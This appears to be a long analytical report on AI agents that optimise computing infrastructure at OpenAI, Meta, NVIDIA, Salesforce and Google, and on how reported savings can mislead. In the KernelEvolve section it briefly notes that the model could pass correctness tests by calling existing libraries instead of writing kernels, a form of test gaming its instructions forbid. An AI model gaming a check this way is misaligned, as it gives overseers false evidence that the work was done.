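Engineers can adjust how many requests a GPU processes together (batching), how they divide the model among several chips (sharding), and how the software manages the KV cache. A larger batch produces more tokens each time the GPU reads the model from memory, but individual users may wait longer and the caches take up more space. Settings that are best for one service may be poor for another, because a service that summarises long reports spends much of its time processing prompts, while one that writes long programs from short instructions spends most of its time generating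 answers.

Engineers relied on rules of thumb here because there were too many combinations of settings to test. Six settings with eight possible values each make 262,144 combinations. At half an hour per test, a single machine would take 15 years to try them all, and the result would be valid for only one type of workload. OpenAI used GPT‑5.6 Sol to analyse production workloads, propose configurations and test them, so that it could tune the servers separately for each type. OpenAI does not say how the model decided which combinations to try, how many it tested or how much the new settings saved.

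### What the two figures leave out

OpenAI's 20% figure is a reduction in cost, and "end-to-end" suggests it covers the whole process of answering a request. The 15% figure is an increase in output, but OpenAI does not define "token-generation efficiency", which could mean tokens per pass, per second or per hour of GPU time. If it means tokens per GPU-hour, a 15% increase cuts the GPU time per generated token by 13% but does not change the time spent on prompts. OpenAI also does not say whether the two gains overlap.

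Neither figure has a stated baseline or period. OpenAI may have compared its costs with those on the day it released GPT‑5.6 Sol, with those of an earlier model, or with an estimate of what they would have been without the changes. The baseline matters because OpenAI was also improving other parts of its system. Engineering Leadership reports that some servers had outdated processors, which used about twice as much processor capacity for the same work. Switching to newer ones shortened the wait for the first token of an answer by 20%. Agents also stopped sending the full conversation with each request, which made their tasks run about 40% faster. The newsletter does not credit an AI model with either improvement. If the 20% cost saving is a simple before-and-after comparison, changes like these could account for part of it.

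Other changes may have been even larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, citing a report by The Information, describes optimisations that more than halved the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI then reportedly needed only a few hundred GPUs for these users, though it is unclear how many it had needed before or what techniques it used. The report relies on one unnamed source. If the report is right, the meaning of the 20% figure could depend heavily on whether OpenAI set its baseline before or after those optimisations, and whether it counted guest users.

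OpenAI does not name the hardware on which it measured either figure. It trained and served GPT‑5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but its fleet contains several types of chip, and a kernel tuned for one may bring little benefit on another. OpenAI also does not give the share of traffic that the new kernels and draft model handle. If all requests cost the same, a 20% saving on every request would be ten times as large in total as the same saving on a tenth of them.

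The cost of finding the savings is also missing. It would include the engineers' time, the computing power GPT‑5.6 Sol used while it worked, and the GPUs for hundreds of experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of the second item. By mid-August, the top tenth of users in its research organisation were each using more than $7,000 of computation a day through agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $7,000 a day each, ten people would use $2.1 million in 30 days. This is probably small compared with a fifth of the cost of serving a billion users, so the work may well have paid for itself quickly. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the net saving without the other two items.

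### How the wording changed

OpenAI has repeated both figures since July, with different descriptions of the model's part in them. It first repeated them a day later, when it announced lower prices. They next appeared in September in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), where Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, presents the savings as part of the company's business strategy.

| Date | Source | What the model did | What happened to costs |
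|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | OpenAI | "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels" | This and broader kernel work "reduced" serving costs by 20% |
| 30 July | OpenAI | "Within a human-led process, Sol autonomously rewrote and optimized production kernels" | The kernel work "helped reduce" the cost of serving "the model" by 20% |
| 8 September | Friar | "helped improve our production serving software" | This reduced serving costs by 20% |

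The 30 July version is the most cautious. It describes people as being in charge of the process, and "helped reduce" allows for other causes. It also refers to the cost of serving "the model", which in context is GPT‑5.6 Sol, whereas the other two versions could refer to all of OpenAI's models. The amount of money saved would be very different in each case. Friar drops the word "autonomously", but she credits the 20% to improvements in the serving software generally, which could include more than kernels. She attributes the 15% to "additional improvements" and mentions neither the draft model nor the experiments. She explains that the system produces more output from its compute, which suggests that the 15% refers to output per unit of hardware.

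Engineers wrote OpenAI's first account, and the later ones are shorter and for a business audience, so these changes do not show that OpenAI found a mistake in the first. But readers can easily miss the qualifications. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* quotes the sentence of 30 July only from the word "autonomously" onwards, which leaves out the "human-led process".

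OpenAI has said less about costs since it introduced the GPT‑6 models. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in August, had already left out both figures and focused on the company's new chip. Friar's September article appeared after the launch of GPT‑6 Astra but still gives the savings for GPT‑5.6. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna at no more than half the price of their predecessors. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited the lower prices to improvements in inference and caching, but gives no figure for OpenAI's costs.

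The most specific claim about a GPT‑6 model is that a new mode generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one. Harris (2026) reports this on Nvidia's blog, in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. Uday Ruddarraju, who oversees computing technology at OpenAI, told Nvidia that the company had used its internal models to optimise inference for this mode. Nvidia sells the chips, so it also benefits from the claim. The speedup is not evidence of a further cut in costs, because faster answers are not necessarily cheaper to produce. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT‑5.6 Sol's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times faster.

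### What "autonomously" covers

In its July account, OpenAI says the model worked "autonomously" when it rewrote kernels and when it dealt with problems during the draft model's training. OpenAI describes the model's role in the other two areas more modestly, saying that GPT‑5.6 Sol "helps us analyze production traffic" and that with its help "we were able to" tune the configurations. OpenAI also mostly uses "we" to describe the overall process, in which its staff measure how the system behaves, identify the largest gaps, make changes and verify them, and the model speeds up each step.

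Before the model could start, people had trained it to write kernels, maintained the languages it used, and built tools to check its work. OpenAI does not say who chose the kernels to rewrite, how often an engineer corrected the model, or who approved the new code for production. It seems most likely that the model worked alone on tasks people had chosen, and that people checked the results.

Another of OpenAI's claims about the same model supports this reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports on a presentation in which OpenAI said GPT‑5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of GPT‑5.6 Luna's training from a "fairly under-specified prompt". Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training, and that Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job.

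OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents also suggest that people helped with the kernel rewrite. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The rate for kernels in July may have been lower, because the figure covers all kinds of research work over six months in which the models improved, and kernels are easier to test than most research tasks. But rewriting a large model's production kernels would probably take a person more than a day, and agents needed more help as tasks became more complex.

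The model's contribution is still important. Liu estimated that the work on Luna would have taken two experienced researchers about two extra weeks, and called it "a huge deal". His estimate is more informative than the word "autonomously" because it compares the model's work with what people would otherwise have done. OpenAI has given no such estimate for the kernels or the draft model.

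## How Meta and other operators use agents to find waste across a fleet

Meta's agents work mostly on ordinary application code, which engineers keep changing and where each instance of waste is small. Meta's April 2026 account of its Capacity Efficiency Program describes how the agents find the source of this waste and write the fixes.

Meta calls the two sides of the programme offence and defence. On offence, engineers look for changes that would make existing code more efficient. On defence, they look for regressions, which are changes that have made the code slower or more wasteful, and try to fix them.

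### Tools and skills

Both kinds of work begin with finding out which code uses the resources, what changed recently and how engineers solved similar problems before. Meta therefore built a single two-layer platform for both.

The lower layer is a set of tools, each of which lets a language model do one thing, such as query profiling data, fetch experiment results or search the code. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software.

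The upper layer consists of skills, which are written instructions that record what experienced engineers know. A tool can show that a function has become slower, and a skill suggests where the model can look for the cause. For example, one instruction is to check for recent schema changes if the function handles serialisation. Serialisation converts data into a form that a program can store or send, and a schema defines which fields the data contains. If someone adds a large field to the schema, the function has more to convert and slows down, even though its own code is unchanged.

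Offence and defence use the same tools and differ only in their skills. This makes the platform easy to extend, and within a year Meta had added agents for capacity planning and an assistant that answers questions about efficiency. It also makes the agents rely heavily on what people already know. They mostly apply known remedies to new cases, whereas AlphaEvolve can try thousands of variants and discover a formula that nobody had thought of.

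### From an alarm to a pull request

Meta does not publish a complete real case, but its description is detailed enough to construct a hypothetical one. An engineer adds a line to a busy function so that it logs every request, and the fleet's processor use rises by 0.01%. In a fleet of one million identical machines, that would waste the equivalent of 100 machines.

FBDetect, Meta's regression detector, tracks resource use over time and can detect regressions as small as 0.005%. It then compares the functions that slowed down with recent code changes to identify the cause. According to Meta, this step relies mainly on conventional techniques, so most of the investigation is done before the language model starts.

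In the past, FBDetect would notify an engineer, who was expected to fix the problem. In practice, engineers often either rolled back the change, which delayed the new feature, or ignored the regression, which cost extra machines. The AI Regression Solver, the newest part of FBDetect, tries to keep the feature and reduce its cost:

1. The agent looks up the functions that slowed down, the change that caused it, and the exact files and lines involved.
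2. It consults the skill for this type of regression. For logging, a known remedy is sampling, which means recording only some of the requests.
3. It writes a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it takes effect, and sends it to the engineer who made the original change.

In this case, the pull request might change the code to log only one request in 100. The engineer is a good person to review it because they know what the log is for. If their team uses the log to find rare errors, a 1% sample would miss most of them, even though the repair would look successful in measurements of processor use.

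On offence, an engineer starts with a list of opportunities, which are changes that should save resources, such as storing a function's result instead of recomputing it. The engineer chooses one and asks the agent for the code. The agent reads the documentation, earlier examples and the criteria for confirming that the fix works. It then writes the change, checks its syntax and style, and places it in the editor, where the engineer can apply it with one click.

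In both cases, therefore, a person decides whether to accept the code. Meta does not say how many proposals its engineers accept, or how many of the accepted ones save as much as expected. Those two numbers would be a better measure of the agents' usefulness than the number of pull requests they can write.

### How much of the saving belongs to the agents

Meta's post gives two accounts of what recovered the "hundreds of megawatts". The introduction says the agents automate the work, "recovering hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power". The results section credits the programme as a whole and says only that the AI systems "contribute to supporting this effort". The second account is more precise and fits the programme's history better.

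FBDetect was already preventing a lot of waste before Meta added agents. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over seven years of production use, the system each year caught regressions that would have wasted millions of servers if undetected. If a server draws 300 watts, a million servers draw 300 megawatts. The comparison is rough, because the estimate assumes that nobody would have noticed the regressions in any other way, and because preventing waste is different from recovering capacity already in use. Still, the programme could plausibly have reached hundreds of megawatts with little help from agents.

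The megawatts are therefore best attributed to the whole programme, including years of human work. Meta gives no separate figure for the agents, and no baseline or period for the total. An agent's credit for such a saving also depends on what engineers would have fixed without it.

The other main figure, which does concern the agents, is Meta's statement that automated diagnosis "can compress" about 10 hours of manual investigation into about 30 minutes. This covers finding the cause of a problem, but not reviewing and deploying the repair. It is also unclear from the word "can" whether 10 hours is typical or the time for a difficult case.

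The 10-hour figure is probably not typical of the thousands of regressions FBDetect finds each week. At 10 hours each, a thousand investigations would keep 250 engineers busy for a 40-hour week, so most small regressions presumably never received that much attention. When an agent investigates a regression that people would have ignored, it saves no working time, but Meta may get a repair it would not otherwise have had. This is close to Meta's stated aim of having AI handle "the long tail" of small problems so that the programme can save more power without hiring engineers at the same rate.

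### How KernelEvolve searches for kernels

Meta also has an agent that optimises kernels, KernelEvolve, which it uses mainly for the models that choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *KernelEvolve* (Liao et al., 2025) describes more than 1,500 such models running on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, a chip Meta designed. Each type of chip needs its own kernels, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimise one.

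A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. The advertising models use more than 200 different operations to prepare their input, for instance to shorten a user's history or convert an age into an age group. If the chip has no kernel for one of these operations, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers with ordinary processors. Sending data between those servers and the chip adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100.

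Like AlphaEvolve, KernelEvolve has a language model write programs, tests them and builds on the better ones. Its score compares each new kernel with the code that PyTorch, the software library in which Meta's engineers write their models, produces for the same operation:

$$F = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t_{\text{PyTorch}}}{t_{\text{new}}} & \text{if the kernel runs and gives correct results} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

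Here $t$ is the running time. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 2, the score is 1.5. A kernel that takes 1 millisecond and gives wrong answers scores 0.

KernelEvolve stores its attempts as a tree, with each kernel branching into the versions derived from it. It can always continue from the best kernel, or sometimes explore a less promising one that might lead to something better. Before each new attempt, profilers measure where the last kernel lost time. A second language-model agent then searches a library of more than 100 documents for relevant advice. For example, if the chip was waiting for data, the agent retrieves the pages about that chip's memory.

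The library is essential for MTIA, Meta's proprietary chip, because public training data contains almost no code for it. Liao and colleagues report that without these documents, language models write GPU code, which fails to compile or gives wrong results on MTIA.

KernelEvolve can use Claude 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT‑5 from OpenAI, or one of Meta's own language models. Liao and colleagues do not break down their results by model, so some of the gains may depend on a competitor's model.

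One of their searches was for a faster convolution, an operation the model uses to compress a long history of a user's actions into a summary. The early drafts took about 0.5 milliseconds, slower than the 0.34 milliseconds of PyTorch's standard version, but over 300 steps the time fell to about 0.145 milliseconds. The improvement came mainly from fusion, which combines operations into fewer kernels. PyTorch launched five kernels, three of which only rearranged data, while the new version needed two.

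### How Meta tests the kernels

Each file the language model generates contains the new kernel, a plain PyTorch version of the same operation, and code that produces test inputs. A separate program, which the model does not write, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The instructions also forbid the model from calling existing libraries, since it could otherwise pass the test without writing a kernel.

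The two results have to be close, but not identical. For the convolution, a result $y$ passes if

$$|y - r| \le 0.0001 + 0.0005 \times |r|$$

where $r$ is PyTorch's result. If $r$ is 2, the new kernel may be wrong by up to 0.0011. Such tolerances are normal, because a computer rounds its intermediate results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a blog post about the system, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) instead describes the test as "bitwise accuracy", which would require every digit to match. The paper gives the actual tolerances and is the better guide.

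KernelEvolve generated kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on three types of chip, and all 480 passed tests for correctness. It also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test set from Stanford. According to the blog post, the KernelBench kernels were all faster than PyTorch's, but in the paper Liao and colleagues claim only that they were correct. They show the searches for six of the 160 basic operations, and the kernel for addition, though correct, reached only 70% of PyTorch's speed.

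### Speedups for single kernels and whole models

Liao and colleagues summarise their results as speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch, but their more detailed tests show that many of the figures in that summary come from favourable conditions.

| Operation | Speedup in the summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6.5× | 6.5× on the newer MTIA chip. On an Nvidia H100, 2.3× over PyTorch's standard method and 1.6× over a faster one |
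| Combining features in the WuKong model | 4.0× | 2× to 4× with up to 64 features, falling towards 1× with more |
| Part of the InterFormer model | 2.5× | 2.0× to 2.6× when the chip processes up to 256 inputs together, 1.2× to 1.4× above 512. Meta uses 1,024 in production |
| Shortening user histories | 9.8× | 9.8× when the histories are already short enough. 1.4× to 2× when several features need shortening |
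| Sorting numbers into ranges | 9.3× | 2.9× to 9.3× on an older MTIA chip, 2.3× to 3.1× on the newer one |

The baseline explains much of the difference between chips. PyTorch lacked some of the necessary kernels for the older MTIA chip, so it ran those operations on an ordinary processor. Supplying the missing kernels benefits Meta, but a large speedup over that fallback is little evidence of how the agent compares with an expert.

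The convolution on Nvidia and AMD chips is a harder test, because the faster PyTorch method uses libraries optimised by the chip makers. KernelEvolve's version was 1.62 times as fast as that method on an Nvidia H100, but only 1.06 times as fast on an AMD MI350. These are good results for an automated search, but the speedups are much smaller than the figures in the summary.

Kernels tuned for one size of input can also be slow for another. With a larger input that Liao and colleagues picked at random, the convolution kernel took twice as long as the faster PyTorch method. Meta therefore tests the kernels in advance and uses PyTorch's version wherever it is quicker. This keeps the new kernels from slowing down production, but the total saving then depends on how many requests have the right size.

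The blog post gives two figures for whole models, neither of which appears in the main text of the paper. Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60% on Nvidia GPUs. The baseline already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries, so this is a stronger claim than a speedup over unoptimised code. Meta also reports a gain of more than 25% in training throughput for an advertising model on MTIA, but gives no baseline.

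With 60% more throughput, Meta would need 37.5% fewer GPUs to handle the same requests. The gain applies only to Andromeda, and Meta does not say how many GPUs run it or whether it measured the gain on live traffic. Meta does not mention KernelEvolve in its account of the Capacity Efficiency Program, so it is unclear whether the hundreds of megawatts include these savings.

Meta says that KernelEvolve does in hours work that would take experts weeks. Like OpenAI's figures, this claim leaves out the computing used in the search, which may test hundreds of kernels on real chips and call a language model for each one. Liao and colleagues list measuring tokens per kernel as future work.

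### Agents at NVIDIA and Salesforce

Other companies have described agents that work on their own infrastructure but have not published comparable measurements of capacity saved. In November 2026, NVIDIA described the AI Factory Operations Agent, which helps engineers find faults in the company's GPU clusters. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and the system passes it to specialised agents for hardware, monitoring, job recovery and other areas. If a faulty network link slows a training job, the GPU measurements may show only that the chips are waiting. An agent that also has access to the network data is more likely to find the cause.

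NVIDIA recommends that agents investigate with read-only access and show their evidence, so that engineers can check it before they act. The agents are meant to reduce manual work, although finding a fault sooner would also reduce the time expensive GPUs spend idle. NVIDIA has released the code, which is unusual among the systems described here, so another company could use it to measure the effect on its own clusters.

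Salesforce, which sells business software, uses an agent to reduce the processor capacity that its services reserve but do not use. Its platform runs more than 8,000 services on Kubernetes, a widely used cluster scheduler. Appajodu and Sharma explain in *How AI-Driven Kubernetes Optimization Reclaimed Millions from 47% Idle Capacity* that the agent's first version let a language model decide how much capacity each service needed. The model sometimes gave different answers for identical configurations, and it could not weigh all the constraints at once.

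Salesforce then limited the model to finding the configuration files and extracting the relevant settings. A conventional optimisation program now calculates the new values using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole numbers under a set of constraints. The program always produces the same answer for the same inputs. The agent then writes a pull request for the team that owns the service.

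The agent changes only the processor capacity that a service reserves, not its upper limit. For instance, a service might reserve 8 cores and have a limit of 10, but use only 2 on a normal day. If the agent lowers the reservation to 3, Kubernetes can give the 5 freed cores to other jobs, and the service can still use up to 10 when they are free. Keeping the limit unchanged makes a mistake less dangerous, but the service could slow down if it needs more than 3 cores when the machine is full.

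The Salesforce article has "Reclaimed Millions" in its headline but gives no measured saving. The 47% is the share of Kubernetes spending that went on idle capacity, not the amount the agent recovered.

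## How a saving is calculated, and how the figure can mislead

After a company changes its software, it can measure what its data centres cost to run, but not what they would have cost without the change. A saving is the difference between the two:

$$\text{saving} = C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}}$$

Both terms are the money, energy or chip time that the same work takes. $C_{\text{with}}$ is a measurement, but $C_{\text{without}}$, the counterfactual, is always an estimate because nobody can run the same data centre through the same week twice.

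Engineers who install more efficient equipment in buildings have the same problem. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), an international protocol for verifying energy savings, states that savings cannot be measured directly because they are an absence of consumption. Under the protocol, engineers start with consumption before the change and adjust it for everything else that has changed. They make routine adjustments for factors such as weather or production volume, and other adjustments for unusual events such as new equipment or a bigger building.

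Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in one year and 108 GWh in the next, after an agent has improved its software. Traffic has grown by 20%. The saving depends on what the engineers assume about the second year:

| Assumption | Estimated use without the agent's change | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use grows in proportion to traffic | 120 GWh | 12 GWh (10%) |
| The same, but new servers would have cut use by 5% anyway | 114 GWh | 6 GWh (5.3%) |
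| 40 GWh is fixed, and only the rest grows with traffic | 112 GWh | 4 GWh (3.6%) |

The meter readings are the same in all three rows, yet the largest saving is three times the smallest. The protocol therefore calls for engineers to choose cautiously when they must use judgement, and to publish their data and assumptions. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California (LBNL, 2019) also recommends that each claim include a description of the model behind the estimate, an assessment of how well the model fits the baseline period, and a list of unusual events.

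### Parts, wholes and units

A large gain in one part of a system can be a small gain overall. If a task takes 1 unit of time, and an agent makes a fraction $f$ of it run $s$ times as fast, the new total is

$$T_{\text{new}} = 1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the time saved by speeding up one part of a program is limited by that part's share of the total running time. Google's faster kernel ran 1.23 times as fast as the old one and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If $f$ is the old kernel's share of the training time, then $0.99 = 1 - f + f/1.23$, so $f$ is about 0.05. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have saved only about 5%. Because Google rounds the 1%, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

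The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. If a chip runs the kernel while it waits for data from another machine, a faster kernel finishes sooner, but the chip still has to wait for the data, so the job takes just as long.

Units cause a different confusion. A 20% lower cost per token, the figure OpenAI reports, means 25% more tokens for the same money, because $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Both numbers describe the same improvement, and the gap between them widens as the improvement grows:

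| Reduction in cost per token | Increase in tokens for the same money |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

A company can report whichever number sounds better, so readers have to convert two companies' figures to the same form before comparing them.

A percentage saving in computing capacity, cost, power or training time does not imply an equal percentage saving in the others. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running a server, using 20% less electricity lowers that cost by 2%. A kernel that finishes 20% sooner frees GPU time, but the company has already paid for its GPUs and saves money only if it can buy or rent fewer of them. The energy used may fall by less than 20%, because a chip that spends less time waiting for data can draw more power while it runs.

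### Combining several gains

OpenAI writes that its separate improvements "compound", which means they multiply. Its 20% cut leaves 80% of the original cost. If the better draft model then produces 15% more tokens for the same money, the cost per token falls to $0.80/1.15 = 0.70$ of the original. The total reduction is 30%, less than the 35% from adding the two figures.

Even the 30% figure is correct only if the gains are independent and both apply to the whole cost. If the draft model's gain applies only to generating tokens, and generation accounts for 60% of the cost, the total reduction is 26%. If OpenAI already included the draft model's gain in the 20%, the total reduction is 20%.

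Gains can also overlap when two changes remove the same waste. If one agent halves the number of times a program calls a function, and another makes the function twice as fast, either change alone would halve the total time spent running the function. Together they cut it by three quarters, but separate reports might each claim half, which would add up to all of it.

### The best of many measurements

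An agent may test thousands of changes and keep the one with the best score, but that score is partly luck. Suppose it tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and the random error in its measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5%, meaning that about two thirds of the measurements fall within 0.5% of the true value. On average, the best of the 1,000 will look 1.6% better than the baseline.

| Worthless changes tested | Average apparent gain of the best one |
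|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on the problem in randomised experiments, notes that researchers define its size in several ways. The most relevant for a reported saving is the gap between the estimate for the selected option and that option's true average.

The error grows with measurement noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger, according to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). Small savings are therefore the least reliable, and many infrastructure savings are around 1%. A developer can largely solve the problem by measuring the winner again on fresh data, because the lucky error is unlikely to recur. In the example, second measurements would average zero.

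*Breaking the Winner's Curse* says large-scale replication is too expensive for companies that test many changes to their products. Replication is easier for a kernel, because only the winning version needs another test and each run may take milliseconds. Averaging 25 runs with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5% to 0.1%. A second test of a scheduler, however, could take several more weeks on thousands of machines.

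If a second test is impractical, engineers can use what they know about earlier changes to correct the estimate. If the true effects of such changes are spread around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the true effect is

$$\text{measured gain} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.25% and $\sigma$ at 0.5%, the factor is 0.2, so a measured gain of 1.6% becomes an estimated 0.3%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The adjustment is only as good as the estimate of $\tau$, which depends on the company having kept records of its failures as well as its successes.

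Engineers also need to measure the baseline again. If they timed the old kernel only once, while the machine was slow, every new candidate will look better than it is. Retesting only the winner would not correct this, because its time would still be compared with the slow baseline.

### Credit and the cost of the search

Even an accurately measured saving may not all be due to the agent. Suppose an agent finds a change worth $100,000 a month that engineers would have found six months later. The agent saved the company $600,000, no matter how long the change stays in use. If the search cost $150,000 in computing and staff time, the net benefit is $450,000.

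Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert effort on a kernel. If so, experts could presumably have improved the kernel too, and part of the agent's contribution was to do it sooner and free them for other work. Engineers used to choose OpenAI's server settings by rules of thumb, so any systematic search might also have found part of the improvement there.

The fairest comparison would give an ordinary tuning program the same computing budget as the agent. Google came close to this with AlphaEvolve's compiler rule, which was only slightly better than the neural network Google already used.

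### Rebound

Using less energy per unit of work reduces total consumption only if the amount of work does not grow enough to cancel the saving. Developers short of capacity tend to use whatever they recover. OpenAI says its main objective in serving models is to produce more tokens with the same hardware, so the hardware will continue to draw power. Meta's "hundreds of megawatts" may likewise be power freed for other work rather than a reduction in what Meta draws from the grid.

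Economists use the term rebound for the part of an expected saving that increased use cancels out. If energy per token falls by 20% and the number of tokens rises by 25%, total energy use does not change. If the number of tokens rises by 40% instead, total energy use rises by 12%.

How much of this is rebound depends on why usage grew. If users would have wanted 40% more tokens anyway, energy use would have risen by 40% without the change, and the 20% saving is real. If all the growth came from lower prices that the change made possible, energy use would have stayed the same without it, and the more efficient software has increased energy use by 12%. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. A developer cannot tell where from measurements of its own machines, because that depends on how customers respond to price.

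### DeepMind's cooling studies

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, began publishing results on data-centre cooling long before language-model agents existed. Its cooling systems used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. Its publications vary widely in how much detail they give about the comparison used to calculate the savings, so they are useful examples of good and bad practice.

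Google trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, and the system recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, and that this was equivalent to a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead". PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The overhead is the amount by which PUE exceeds 1, the value it would have if all the electricity went to the computing equipment.

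Suppose the data centre had a PUE of 1.12. Cutting the overhead of 0.12 by 15% would lower the PUE to 1.102 and reduce the building's total electricity use by 1.6%. The same improvement can be reported as a 40% cut in cooling energy, a 15% cut in overhead or a 1.6% cut in total electricity use.

Evans and Gao described tests at a single data centre and a plan to extend the system to others. Ten years later, Data Centre Magazine (2026) described their result as a 15% improvement in "overall" PUE across Google's global fleet. A 15% improvement on a PUE of 1.12 would give 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

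The evidence Evans and Gao published was a graph of one "typical day of testing". PUE dropped when engineers turned the system's recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. The rise suggests that the recommendations caused the drop, because a lasting change such as a repaired pump would have kept PUE low. But one day is too short to establish an average saving, since cooling depends heavily on the weather. Evans and Gao also describe the saving as "up to 40 percent" in one place and as a consistent 40% in another.

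Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much work, so by 2018 an AI system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports an average saving of about 30% across several data centres after a few months of operation.

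An average over several sites is more informative than a maximum at one site. DeepMind says it restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings for safety, which would also make the saving smaller. It does not describe how it estimated what energy use would have been without the system. It attributes the growth in savings over time to the system learning from more data, but weather may also have contributed. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water, so savings could grow between summer and winter even if the system learned nothing.

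DeepMind and Google then tested a similar system with Trane Technologies, which makes cooling equipment and control systems for buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month experiments at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

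The AI system and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and how much cooling the building needed. They compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each group by the time spent in it.

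The following made-up figures show why it helps to match the hours in this way:

| | Conventional controller | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 300 hours at 200 kW | 500 hours at 180 kW |
| Hot hours | 500 hours at 400 kW | 300 hours at 360 kW |
| Average over all hours | 325 kW | 247.5 kW |

The AI system uses 10% less power in both cool and hot hours. Comparing the overall averages makes the saving look like 24%, because the AI system happened to run in more of the cool hours.

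The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the university as the 9% site and the mixed-use building as the 13% site, and describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The system stayed within comfort and equipment limits about as often as Trane's controller did, so the saving did not come from letting the buildings get too warm.

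Engineers had also tuned Trane's controller before the experiments, which makes the comparison fairer. Luo and colleagues point out that the saving would probably have been larger against an average controller. If the tuning had cut energy use by 5% and the AI system had then saved 9% of the remainder, comparing energy use before the tuning with energy use under the AI system would have overstated the AI system's saving as 13.6%.

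Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of the whole cooling plant. A meter on the chillers alone would have exaggerated the saving, because the AI system sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which allowed the chillers to use less power. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's protocol calls such side effects "interactive effects" if they fall outside the area that engineers measure, and normally requires an estimate of them.

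The study leaves some uncertainty about savings over a whole year. The AI system saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was running near its limits, which left the system few choices. The protocol recommends measuring for at least one full operating cycle, which for cooling would normally be a year. Luo and colleagues also found that savings grew during the experiment, but could not tell whether the cause was better predictions, software fixes or cooler weather.

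The commercial buildings were harder to control than a data centre, because they had several chillers and their demand for cooling changed with the number of people inside. The lower percentages therefore don't show that the earlier claims were false. The 2022 figures are more credible because readers can see how the researchers estimated the counterfactual. But the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, so the figures are still self-reported.

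### Google's tests of a virtual-machine scheduler

Google has published a similarly careful evaluation of a change to Borg, the scheduler that AlphaEvolve also modified. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a cloud customer can rent, and several usually share one physical machine, called a host. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts how long each virtual machine will run and groups those that should finish at about the same time, so that whole hosts become empty. Engineers designed the method, and its predictions come from a conventional machine-learning model, not a language-model agent.

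Ling and colleagues explain that a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the workload and the number of hosts change constantly. In three pools of hosts, they therefore applied the new method to half the hosts and kept the old one on the rest. Both halves faced the same changes in demand, so the researchers could use the half on the old method to estimate what would have happened without the new one.

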